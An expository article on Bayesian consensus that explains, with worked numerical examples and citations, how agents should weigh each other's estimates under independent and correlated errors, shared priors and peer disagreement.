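# Bayesian consensus and disagreement: what happens when agents update on each other's estimates

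## What does an agent learn from another agent's estimate?

Bayesian consensus, a topic in epistemology, statistics and economic theory, concerns agents who are uncertain about some quantity, tell one another their best estimates and revise their own in response. An agent is anything that holds probabilities and can change them, such as a person, a forecasting firm or a computer program. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Researchers study how much an agent can learn from another agent's estimate, whether repeated exchange leads a group to agree on one estimate, and whether that estimate is good.

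Agents often exchange estimates because exchanging everything behind them would take too long. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes an expert on economic history and an expert on current monetary policy who want to forecast next year's unemployment rate. Telling each other everything they know would take years, but they can trade forecasts in minutes. Sometimes agents can no longer share the evidence because they don't remember it. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) mentions acquaintances who share an impression but have long since forgotten what it was based on.

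### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben each weigh the same crate. Ana's estimate is 100 kg, with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Ben's is 130 kg, with a standard deviation of 20 kg. They measured separately, neither knew anything useful about the crate beforehand, and each knows how reliable the other's scale is. They then tell each other their estimates.

An estimate here is the mean of a probability distribution. Ana's distribution is normal (a bell curve), so its mean and variance describe it completely. The mean locates the centre and the variance measures the spread. Ana gives a probability of about 68% to the range from 90 to 110, which is one standard deviation either side of her estimate, and about 95% to the range from 80 to 120. Ben's 68% range runs from 110 to 150. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is 100 for Ana and 400 for Ben. Precision is one divided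 by the variance, or 0.01 for Ana and 0.0025 for Ben. Ana is therefore four times as precise as Ben, although her standard deviation is half of his.

The disagreement alone gives Ana and Ben little reason to distrust each other, even though his number is three of her standard deviations above hers, enough that she might suspect a blunder. The gap reflects the errors of both scales. The variance of the gap between two independent measurements is the sum of their variances, here 500, so the gap has a standard deviation of about 22. If both scales work exactly as described, a gap of 30 or more would occur roughly 18% of the time.

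When Ana hears "130", the distribution she already holds is her prior, meaning her probabilities before she takes in this piece of evidence. Her posterior is what she holds afterwards. The words are relative to the evidence in question: the distribution centred on 100 was her posterior after she read her own scale, and it is her prior when Ben speaks. To get from one to the other she needs a likelihood, which states, for each weight the crate might have, how probable it is that Ben would report 130. Bayes' theorem then tells her to multiply:

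posterior(x) = prior(x) × likelihood(130, if the weight is x) ÷ a constant

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to one. Before Ben spoke, Ana found weights of 90 and 110 equally plausible, since each lies one standard deviation from 100. If the crate weighs 110, Ben's reading is one of his standard deviations too high; if it weighs 90, his reading is two too high. Under the normal curve, the smaller error is about four and a half times as probable as the larger one, so Ana should now consider 110 more plausible than 90 by the same factor. Doing the same multiplication for every possible weight gives her whole posterior, and its mean is her new estimate.

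Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved a general version of this for a decision maker who consults a single expert about a continuous quantity. If the expert is calibrated, meaning that outcomes he gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, the decision maker should multiply his own prior by the expert's distribution.

The likelihood is in effect a model of the speaker, and it can get very complicated. Martins (2008), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, points out that a speaker's estimate also reflects earlier conversations, so a complete likelihood would have to include how the speaker models everybody else and how many exchanges the speaker has had. Ana can leave these out because Ben has not yet talked to anyone.

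### Evidence or compromise

Ana can respond to Ben's number in two ways. She can treat it as evidence about what Ben saw, and infer the reading on his scale from his estimate of 130. Or she can compromise, as a buyer and a seller do when they haggle, and move to the midpoint between their estimates, 115. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe the same choice for agents who share a prior, receive private information and announce their posteriors. Each agent can update the prior on the announcements, as they would on any other information, or take a weighted average of the announced numbers. The second response is called linear averaging when the average is an arithmetic mean.

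In Ana's case the two responses are hard to tell apart, since both give her a number between 100 and 130. The midpoint ignores the greater precision of her estimate. Weighting the estimates in proportion to their precision would fix that, but this kind of fix doesn't work in other cases.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a coin that lands heads an unknown fraction y of the time. At first, every y between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the estimate of y is 1/2. Two observers then each see one flip that the other doesn't, and both see heads. Heads is more likely when y is higher, so each observer's distribution for y changes from uniform to one with density 2y. Its mean is 2/3, which both observers report.

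If both observers report 2/3, averaging the reports gives 2/3 under any weights. But an observer who treats the other's report as evidence can infer that the other saw heads, because tails would have led to a report of 1/3. The observer now knows of two heads, so the density becomes 3y² and its mean 3/4. Both observers should therefore raise their estimates from 2/3 to 3/4, even though they already agreed.

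A flat prior over the coin's bias has the same effect on the estimate as one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. Each report of 2/3 therefore stands for two heads in three flips, only one of which was real. Averaging the reports amounts to pooling them into four heads in six flips, which is still 2/3 but counts the imaginary pair twice. Counting that pair only once gives three heads in four flips, or 3/4. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that a Bayesian combination tends to be more extreme than the average because every forecast puts some weight on the prior information, and the combined forecast needs that weight only once. Ana and Ben started with no useful information in common, so there was nothing to count twice, and their combined estimate lies between the two reports.

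How much an agent can learn from a report therefore depends on where the evidence behind it came from. If the two observers had watched the same flip, their only evidence would be one head, and both should keep their estimates at 2/3. Weatherson (2024), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, makes this point about listeners who are disposed to defer to two experts. A listener should try to update on the evidence that the experts updated on, but can't determine how without a view of how the experts are related.

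A speaker's estimate also depends on their prior. Someone who leaned towards heads from the start could report 2/3 without having seen a single flip. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider hypotheses about chances, such as a coin's bias. They show that a listener who knows the speaker's prior and hears their whole distribution can divide out the prior to isolate the effect of the speaker's evidence, provided the speaker's and listener's evidence are independent given the bias. A listener who doesn't know the prior and multiplies the two distributions anyway ends up with a blend of both priors, updated on all the evidence. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming a common prior, so that agents with the same evidence would hold the same probabilities.

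Compromise can also produce the right estimate with the wrong degree of certainty. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two friends start from the flat prior and each flip the same coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other 15. Averaging their distributions gives a curve with two humps, one near each friend's result, while updating on all 40 flips, 20 of them heads, gives a single peak at 1/2. Both curves have a mean of 1/2, but the standard deviation is about 0.25 for the averaged curve and about 0.08 for the other, roughly a tenfold difference in precision (the inverse of the variance). If the friends averaged, they would go on to give far too much weight to the next opinion they heard.

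The same contrast appears with yes-or-no questions, where a probability serves as the estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in a dosage, after allowing for the chance that she miscalculated, and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently. The colleague is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging the two figures would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but her confidence should rise because a second calculation supports her answer. This requires only that the colleague be more likely to report 96% if the dosage is correct than if it is wrong. That condition is easy to meet, though it would fail if the colleague had just copied the doctor's figure and lowered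 it slightly.

Compromising by averaging estimates is simpler than treating them as evidence, which requires an agent to have a likelihood for every report she might hear. Easwaran and colleagues count more than 300,000 possibilities for an agent with opinions about just two propositions and two peers who state their probabilities in steps of a tenth. They also doubt that real people have such likelihoods. For example, someone who has just met a professor from a distant university has no prior opinion about what that professor will think. Averaging needs only the numbers and some weights, but the coin example shows that it can discard information the reports plainly carry.

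### Where an exchange can end

The pooled estimate is the number the agents would hold if they shared all their evidence, not just their conclusions. For the two observers of the coin, it is 3/4 if they watched different flips and 2/3 if they watched the same one. It can differ from the true value. If a fair coin lands heads on both flips, which happens a quarter of the time, the pooled estimate is 3/4 although the truth is 1/2. But no other estimate based on the same evidence has a smaller expected squared error, so Frongillo and colleagues sometimes call it the "truth".

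A group has reached consensus when all its agents hold the same estimate, accurate or not. An exchange has stalled when the reports stop changing but the estimates still differ from one another or from the pooled estimate. An exchange can therefore stall even when the group has reached consensus, because the shared estimate may differ from the pooled one.

When the coin observers treat each other's reports as evidence, they end up agreeing on the pooled estimate. Each hears 2/3, infers a second head, and moves to 3/4, after which neither can learn more from the other. If they averaged their estimates instead, they would also agree, but on the worse estimate of 2/3.

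Agents who reason flawlessly can also settle on a worse estimate than they would reach by pooling their information. Frongillo and colleagues give two agents one random bit each, a 0 or a 1, and ask for the probability that the bits differ. Each agent says 1/2, and would have said 1/2 with the opposite bit, so neither can infer anything from the other's report. If they showed each other their bits, they would know the answer for certain. Their estimates agree, but each is 1/2 away from the pooled estimate. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) traces this possibility to a 1982 paper by the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis.

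Someone who sees only the reports cannot always tell whether the observers have used all their evidence. Two observers who both report 2/3 may have used all of it, or they may have a second flip that they haven't used.

Lasting disagreement is easier to recognise, though estimates that differ after one round may still be changing. If Ana and Ben each decided that the other's scale was broken and ignored the other's report, their estimates would stay at 100 and 130. Martins simulated 10,000 agents who allowed for the possibility that the other agent knew nothing about the matter. Fairly certain agents whose certainty never changed settled into seven separate opinions, while less certain ones reached consensus. The agents used a simple rule derived from Bayes' theorem rather than the full calculation.

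### Three agents in a line

Two agents who talk directly can be sure whose evidence they are hearing, but this is no longer guaranteed with three. Suppose A and C talk only to B, and B talks to both. Each has measured the same quantity once, with results of 0 for A, 3 for B and 9 for C. The measurements are independent and equally precise, and none of the agents had useful information beforehand.

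Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, study networks of this kind, in which every agent tells its neighbours its current estimate in each round. When the measurements are normally distributed with equal precision, the best estimate from all of them is their average, which for the line is 4. But A, who measured 0, and C, who measured 9, learn about each other's measurements only through B's estimates, which also include B's own measurement of 3.

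## How much weight should another agent's estimate get?

Ana has an easier problem than the agents in the line because Ben's estimate of 130 kg reflects one reading on one scale. She only has to decide how far it should move her from 100 kg.

### Two independent estimates

Since Ana and Ben knew nothing useful about the crate beforehand, they start from a flat prior. After her own reading, Ana's probability for a weight x is proportional to exp(−(x − 100)²/200), the normal curve with mean 100 and variance 100. The likelihood of Ben's report is proportional to exp(−(x − 130)²/800). To multiply the two, she adds the exponents. Leaving out the factor of −1/2 that they share, the sum is:

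(x − 100)²/100 + (x − 130)²/400 = (x − 106)²/80 + 1.8

The 1.8 is the same for every x, so it becomes part of the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This leaves a normal curve with mean 106 and variance 80. Ben multiplies the same two curves and gets the same answer, so his estimate falls by 24 kg while Ana's rises by 6 kg.

In general, the precisions add, and the new estimate is the precision-weighted average of the reports A and B:

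estimate = (pA × A + pB × B) ÷ (pA + pB)

Ana's precision pA is 0.01 and Ben's pB is 0.0025, so her report gets four-fifths of the weight and his gets one-fifth. The total precision is 0.0125, or 1/80. A third independent reading would add its precision to the total. Morris, in *Combining Expert Judgments*, also derived a multiplicative rule for several experts.

These weights do not depend on the curves being normal. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, Bates and Granger (1969) looked for the weights that minimise the variance of a combined forecast's error. For two unbiased forecasts with independent errors, minimising that variance gives the same weights.

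Oddly, the size of the disagreement has no effect on the final certainty in the normal model. Ana and Ben would end up with a variance of 80 whether Ben reported 101 or 200. In practice, a reading of 200 would make them wonder whether one of the scales was broken, but the model treats the stated variances as known.

### Correlated errors

Suppose that both scales read too high on warm days and too low on cold ones. Ben's reading then partly repeats Ana's error, and she should treat it differently. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a consensus model for such cases. With two normal estimates and a flat prior, the weight on Ana's report is

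(vB − c) ÷ (vA + vB − 2c)

where vA and vB are the variances and c is the covariance of the errors, which equals their correlation times the two standard deviations. Ben's report gets the remaining weight, (vA − c) ÷ (vA + vB − 2c).

One way to derive this is to work out how much of the gap between the reports comes from Ana's error. The gap is Ben's error minus hers, so its variance is vA + vB − 2c and its covariance with her error is c − vA. Her best guess at her own error is the gap times (c − vA) ÷ (vA + vB − 2c). If the errors are independent, that is 30 × (−100) ÷ 500 = −6. Her reading is probably 6 kg too low, so she moves to 106 kg.

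For Ana and Ben the covariance is 200 times the correlation, which gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Weight on Ben's report | Combined estimate (kg) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 106 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 103.75 | 93.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 82.9 | 54.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 70 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, Ben's report does not help Ana improve her estimate. His errors are twice as large as hers, so at this correlation, if her reading is 10 kg too high, his will on average be 10 kg too high. His report is in effect her reading plus noise unrelated to her error.

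At a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate is 90, which is lower than either report. If Ana's reading is 10 kg too high, Ben's is 16 kg too high on average, so a shared error tends to push his reading further from the truth than hers. When he reports more than she does, the most likely explanation is that both readings are too high and his is worse. Under the formula, Ana's estimated error is a third of the 30 kg gap, so she should subtract 10 kg from her reading.

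The explanation is easiest to see when the correlation is perfect. Ben's error is then exactly twice Ana's, so the gap between the reports equals her error. She subtracts 30 from 100 and knows the crate weighs 70 kg.

Ben's report can therefore be useful to Ana even when its weight is negative, and the negative weight is no reason to distrust him. At a correlation of 0.8, his report reduces her variance from 100 to 80, as much as an independent report would. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, likewise explain that one can use the less reliable forecast to work out how far to correct the better one. They also show that the weight is negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 for Ana and Ben.

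Ben's weight also depends on how the shared error affects each reading. If the warm weather added the same amount to both readings, on top of independent errors, the covariance would equal the variance of that shared amount. It could not exceed Ana's total variance, so Ben's weight could fall to zero but no further. His weight can be negative only if the shared error shifts his reading more than hers. For example, the correlation would be 0.8 if the weather shifted her reading by an amount with variance 80 and his by twice that amount, with independent errors making up the rest of each variance.

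If Ana ignored the correlation, she would move to 106 and believe her variance was 80. At a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of that estimate is 112, so she would have done better to ignore Ben. Mancisidor, Jenssen and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Dependent Expert Distributions in Multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, warn of the same overconfidence in machine-learning systems that combine several kinds of data about one object. In their example, two estimates have variances of 3 and 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.75, but the correct figure is almost exactly 1. The correct weight on the less precise estimate is −0.02, so it contributes almost nothing.

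With more than two reports, the weights depend on every pair of errors. Mossel and colleagues compute them by inverting the covariance matrix, the table of the errors' variances and covariances. Each report's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse, divided by the sum of all the inverse's entries.

If all the reports are equally precise and every pair has the same positive correlation, the best weights are equal, but additional reports soon add little. Ten reports with a variance of 100 each and correlations of 0.25 are about as informative as three independent ones. An unlimited number would be only as informative as four, because the variance of their average never falls below 25. Clemen and Winkler found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that the value of an additional source can fall rapidly when sources are dependent. *Methods for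 Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) treats a panel of dependent experts as equivalent to an independent panel of the same size or smaller.

### When nobody knows the correlation

Ana can use Winkler's formula only if she knows the covariance. In practice, forecasters have to estimate it from past errors, and small mistakes can change the weights greatly. Suppose two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 10 and 11 and a correlation of 0.95. The second forecaster should get a weight of −0.375. If a short track record led Ana to swap the two standard deviations, she would give the second forecaster a weight of 1.375.

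Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, name this instability as an important reason why weights that allow for accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly in practice. Clemen (1989) had earlier concluded, in the review *Combining forecasts*, that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. These findings concern estimated weights, so they don't show that the formula is wrong when the covariances are known.

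Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this is equivalent to using smaller variances and covariances. For Ana and Ben at a correlation of 0.8, banning negative weights has the same effect as reducing the covariance from 160 to 100 and Ben's variance from 400 to 280. That reduction is sensible if the high correlation was partly due to chance in the data.

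Zero is still an arbitrary lower limit for a weight. Radchenko and colleagues let the data determine how negative a weight may be, and tested this on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Compared with equal weights, their method could improve inflation forecasts by more than 10% and unemployment forecasts by more than 20%.

Robots that share measurements often have no track record from which to estimate the correlation between their estimates. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes a cautious rule for this case, called covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of the two precisions instead of adding them as the rule for independent estimates does. Combining two estimates that each have variance 1 gives a variance of 0.5 under the independent rule and 1 under covariance intersection.

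When the unknown is a single number, the weighted average of two precisions is highest when all the weight is on the larger one, so Ana would keep her estimate of 100 and Ben would adopt it. Neither would be overconfident, however correlated their errors were, but they would miss the improvement to 80 that is possible with independent scales.

### Correcting for a shared prior

Agents can also share good evidence. Suppose Cora and Dan both read a shipping label that lists a crate's weight as 100 kg, and they know such labels have an error variance of 100. The label gives them a common prior with mean 100 and variance 100. Each then weighs the crate on a separate scale, also with an error variance of 100, and both scales show 120 kg. Each gives the label and the scale equal weight and reports 110 kg, with a variance of 50.

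Together they have one label at 100 and two readings at 120, all equally precise, so their pooled estimate should be 113.3, with a variance of 33.3. If they instead took the precision-weighted average of their reports, they would count the label twice, stay at 110 and claim a variance of 25.

They can reach that figure without revealing their readings. Each report has a precision of 0.02 and contains the label, which has a precision of 0.01. They add the two reports and subtract the label once:

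(0.02 × 110 + 0.02 × 110 − 0.01 × 100) ÷ (0.02 + 0.02 − 0.01) = 113.3

*Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) gives the general version for networks of robots, which is to multiply the two agents' distributions and divide by the distribution based on the information they share. To know what they share, the agents must either record where information came from or communicate over a network without loops. Alternatively, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests, agents that agree on a prior can send only the information they have added to it. Cora would then report 120 with a precision of 0.01, and Dan could combine it directly with his own estimate.

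The correction moves the answer away from the prior mean, in this case above both reports. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, proved that when forecasters use different information accurately, a rule whose answer always lies strictly between differing forecasts cannot, in practice, use all the information in them. Ana and Ben's 106 is consistent with this result because their flat prior contains no shared information to subtract. Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, show that for a wide class of distributions, the Bayesian update is a weighted sum of the reports plus a constant, which disappears when the priors are uninformative.

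Someone who knows the prior but not how the agents' information overlaps cannot calculate the exact correction. Neyman and Roughgarden propose averaging the forecasts and then multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a fixed factor. For Cora and Dan the right factor is 4/3, since it turns a distance of 10 into 13.3. If they had both read the same scale, the factor would be 1, because they would have no further evidence to combine.

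Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much a rule reduces the expected squared error of the prior mean, as a share of the reduction possible with all the evidence. They assume, roughly, that each piece of evidence is worth less than the one before. With two forecasters, simple averaging then guarantees about 71% of the possible reduction, and the best fixed factor raises the guarantee to 76%. Forecasters make similar adjustments to probabilities for yes-or-no claims.

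An organiser can also ask the agents about the overlap. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes that respondents give their own estimate and predict the average of the others' estimates. Before hearing from Dan, Cora thinks the crate weighs 110 kg, so she expects his scale to show about 110. She also knows he will average his reading with the label, so she predicts he will report 105. The 5 kg difference suggests that part of her estimate comes from information she expects him to share.

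### When agents leave out their precision

People often give a number without saying how certain they are. A listener then has to guess the speaker's precision, and may assume that it equals their own. With independent errors and a flat prior, this turns the precision-weighted average into a simple average. Ana would assume that Ben's scale is as good as hers, Ben would assume that her scale is as bad as his, and both would move to 115.

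They would agree, but the best weighting gives 106. The variance of the simple average is (100 + 400) ÷ 4 = 125. Ben gains a lot, since his variance was 400. Ana loses, because her variance would have been 100 if she had ignored him and 80 with the right weights. She would not notice the loss, since she would think she had combined two good readings and reduced her variance to 50. Ben would think the variance was 200.

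A simple average with one independent partner improves an agent's estimate only if the partner's variance is less than three times the agent's own. Ben's variance is four times Ana's, so a simple average would make her estimate worse. If their two scales were equally good, the simple average would be the best possible rule.

### Agents who know that they make mistakes

So far, every agent has calculated perfectly. In *A Model Disagreement*, the economist Robin Hanson asks how much weight two agents should give each other's estimates when both know that their reasoning contains errors. He calls such agents "Bayesian wannabes".

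In his model, the truth is the sum of many independent clues, each with a mean of zero. Agent A sees the first clue and reports an estimate. Agent B sees that report and the second clue, then reports its own estimate, and so on. Each clue is part of the answer, unlike the scale readings, which were noisy measurements of the whole.

Perfect Bayesians would add their new clue to the other agent's last report and put no weight on their own previous report. Suppose the first three clues are 5, −2 and 4. A reports 5, B adds −2 and reports 3, and A adds 4 and reports 7. A has no reason to give its earlier 5 any weight, because B's 3 already includes it. Giving it weight would undo some of B's contribution.

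Hanson then adds random error to each agent's calculation. The agents know how large these errors tend to be and adjust for them. They remember only their latest clue and the last two reports, one from each side. He calculated the weights that such agents would use after ten reports:

| Variance of each new clue | Variance of thinking errors | Weight on own last report | Weight on other's last report |
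|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent's own last report becomes useful again because it doesn't contain the error that the other agent has made since. The other agent's report includes one more clue, so it still gets at least as much weight in every row. Very large errors make both reports unreliable, so both weights fall and the agents stay closer to the prior mean of zero. In the last row, the weights add up to only a half.

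The weights become lopsided when one agent reasons better than the other. In Hanson's example, both agents get clues with a variance of 1, but A's thinking errors have a variance of 1 and B's have a variance of 4. A puts a weight of 0.67 on its own last report and 0.32 on B's. B puts 0.17 on its own and 0.51 on A's. A still gives B's report considerable weight because B has seen clues that A hasn't. If B gets no clues and A reasons without error, A ignores B.

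Both agents in this model know and agree on how error-prone each of them is. If each believed the other was the worse reasoner, each could give their own last report the weight of 0.67, although the model justifies that weight for at most one of them.

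## Is averaging probabilities a rational way to respond to disagreement?

The agents in Hanson's model know how error-prone each of them is. People who disagree often know only that they are about equally good at judging the question. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and usually also require that they have the same evidence. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives the example of two people with equally good eyesight at the finish line of a close horse race. One sees horse A win and the other sees horse B win. Many people find it obvious that both should now be unsure which horse won.

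### The equal weight view

According to the equal weight view, a peer's opinion should count for as much as one's own. The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen have both defended it. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, quote a case of Christensen's in which two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes for a shared meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks they should now give the two answers roughly equal probability.

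Defenders of the view consider what would happen over many disagreements. Suppose someone gave their own judgement a 70% chance of being right whenever they and a peer named different winners of a race. After 100 such races, they would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude that they were the better judge without checking any results.

Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the peers started with. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But perhaps the evidence supports 0.2 and the first person misread it. Kelly finds it plausible that the second person should still move somewhat, but not that both should move equally far. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 0.3 and both peers misread it, arriving at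 0.7 and 0.9. They meet at 0.8, which is reasonable under the equal weight view.

A defender of averaging could reply that to hold a reasonable opinion, peers must split the difference and must also have read the evidence correctly. Kelly answers that the peers who began at 0.8 and 0.2 would then both hold 0.5 on the same evidence, yet only one would be reasonable.

He also thinks the view depends on the strong assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one probability. In Bayesian terms, this means there is only one rational prior. If the evidence allowed a range of probabilities, two people with slightly different estimates could both be within it, and neither would need to change their estimate.

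Philosophers have mostly responded negatively to views of this kind, according to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025). Still, Kelly's objection gives the peers little practical help, because the one who misread the evidence may feel just as confident as the other. They could go through the evidence again together, but they would then be exchanging more than estimates. Kelly himself accepts that someone who has only the opinions of several peers to go on should weigh them equally.

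### Equal weight without averaging

For Easwaran and colleagues, the essential feature of equal weight is that swapping the two people's probabilities makes no difference to the result. Philosophers have often taken equal weight to mean averaging, but other rules also have this property.

A coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. Two people each see one flip, and each reports a 90% probability that the coin favours heads, so both must have seen heads. The average of their reports is 90%, but the correct probability given what both of them saw depends on whether they saw the same flip.

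The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 90%, for example, is odds of 9. A person updates by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Each observed head has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the two people saw different flips, the odds are 9 × 9 = 81, or a probability of 98.8%. If they saw the same flip, the odds are 9, or 90%.

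Suppose a shared flip and separate flips are equally likely. If the coin favours heads, the probability that both people see heads is 0.9 for a shared flip and 0.81 for separate flips, which averages to 0.855. If it favours tails, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, which average to 0.055. The odds that the coin favours heads are 0.855 ÷ 0.055, or about 15.5, which gives a probability of 94.0%. This is slightly below the midpoint of 90% for a shared flip and 98.8% for separate flips, because the agreement makes it more likely that they saw the same flip.

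If one person had seen heads and the other tails, they would have reported 90% and 10%, and the correct answer would be 50%, which is also the average. Easwaran and colleagues think examples like this have misled philosophers. When two peers are equally confident in opposite directions, any rule that treats both people and both answers alike gives 50%.

They instead propose multiplying the peers' odds, a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is a person's probability for a claim. Upco gives 98.8% for the coin if the flips were separate, and 99.8% for the two doctors who were 97% and 96% confident in a dosage. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that laypeople can sometimes use the same rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

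Upco, which multiplies peers' odds together, needs adjusting when the peers share background knowledge. Suppose two friends know that a beach is sunny 80% of the time, and after separate research each reports a 90% chance of sun. Each friend's odds of 9 already include the shared odds of 4, so multiplying them counts the 4 twice. Dividing by 4 corrects this and gives odds of 9 × 9 ÷ 4, or about 20, which is a probability of 95%.

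Agreement can also be informative when peers have the same evidence, because they may make separate mistakes in interpreting it. Easwaran and colleagues describe two forecasters with the same weather data, which supports either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure that it supports 60%, and so reports a 55% chance of rain. If their errors are independent, each should become 90% sure that the data supports 60% after learning that they agree, and should raise their forecast to 58%. Multiplying their odds of rain directly would give almost 60%, as if they were nearly certain that the data supports 60%.

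### Does it matter when people talk?

Suppose two peers give a claim probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a piece of evidence favors the claim with a likelihood ratio of 9. If they average first, they both hold 0.5, and the evidence then raises this to 0.90. If they both learn the evidence first, their probabilities rise to 0.97 and 0.69, which average to 0.83. The result depends on the order, which means that linear averaging does not commute with conditioning (updating by Bayes' theorem).

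The evidence multiplies both peers' odds by 9, but it raises one probability by 0.17 and the other by 0.49. Averaging the odds geometrically, by taking the square root of their product, avoids the problem. The peers' initial odds are 4 and 1/4, whose geometric mean is 1. If they average first, the evidence then raises their shared odds from 1 to 9. If they learn the evidence first, their odds become 36 and 2.25, whose geometric mean is also 9, so they reach a probability of 0.90 in either order.

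The results change again if only one of them, the person at 0.8, learns the evidence before they talk:

| Rule | Combine, then learn the evidence | Both learn it, then combine | One learns it, then they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average of probabilities | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Product of odds (Upco) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

When both peers have learned the evidence, multiplying their odds counts it twice. When only one has, the geometric mean gives it too little weight, because it multiplies the combined odds by 3 instead of 9. Geometric averaging therefore suits peers who share their evidence, and multiplication suits peers whose evidence is separate. With the two-sided coin, the geometric mean gives 90%, which is correct only if both people saw the same flip. In both situations, the result of linear averaging depends on whether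 the peers average before or after updating.

The result of averaging also depends on the order in which a person meets several peers. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone at 0.3 averages with a peer at 0.5 and then with another at 0.8, and ends at 0.6. Meeting them in the opposite order leads to 0.525, and averaging all three at once gives 0.533. The person could avoid this by counting the opinions already averaged, but would have to remember a separate count for every claim.

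Jehle and Fitelson found that averaging can reverse a belief that both peers share. In their example, both peers think that one claim makes a second less likely. After they average their probabilities for every combination of the two claims, both think the first makes the second more likely. Christensen had written only that peers should come close to splitting the difference, so Jehle and Fitelson also tried looser versions of the rule. In the same example, no update can satisfy their Bayesian requirements while keeping every new probability within 0.05 of the midpoint.

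### A guaranteed loss

A group that bets according to its members' average probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, imagine a company board that bets this way. Half the members give an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half reverse these probabilities. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are independent.

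A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves of the board give this a probability of 5/9, so the bet is worth about $20,560 to them and they accept. A year later, the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The average of the two halves' probabilities for that is 1/2, so the bet seems worth $18,500 and the board accepts again.

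Exactly one of the two bets will pay. The board has spent $38,000 and will receive $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the opposite second bet, with the same result.

The loss comes from averaging again after the news. At the start, the board's average probabilities for the four possible outcomes implied that the balloon factory would have a 5/9 chance if the anvil factory failed. If the board had updated those averages, it would have declined the second bet. Two people who had adopted the averages as their own opinions would do that and avoid the loss. But they would also now believe that the failure of one factory makes the other more likely to succeed, which neither believed before they talked.

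Russell and colleagues require that a group reach the same probabilities whether its members learn something before or after it combines their opinions. Suppose there are at least three possibilities, and the group's probability for a claim depends only on the members' probabilities for that claim. They prove that a rule can then meet the requirement only if one member dictates the answer. They also prove that no rule for two people can meet the requirement, treat both people alike, and always keep a probability they already agree on.

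An example with three suspects illustrates the conflict for rules that also treat the suspects alike. One detective gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and another gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. Both give Z 2/7, so the group should too, and by symmetry X and Y should get 5/14 each. If X then produces an alibi, updating the group's probabilities gives 5/9 for Y and 4/9 for Z. But the first detective now gives Y 2/3 and Z 1/3, while the second gives Y 1/3 and Z 2/3, so by symmetry the group should give Y and Z 1/2 each.

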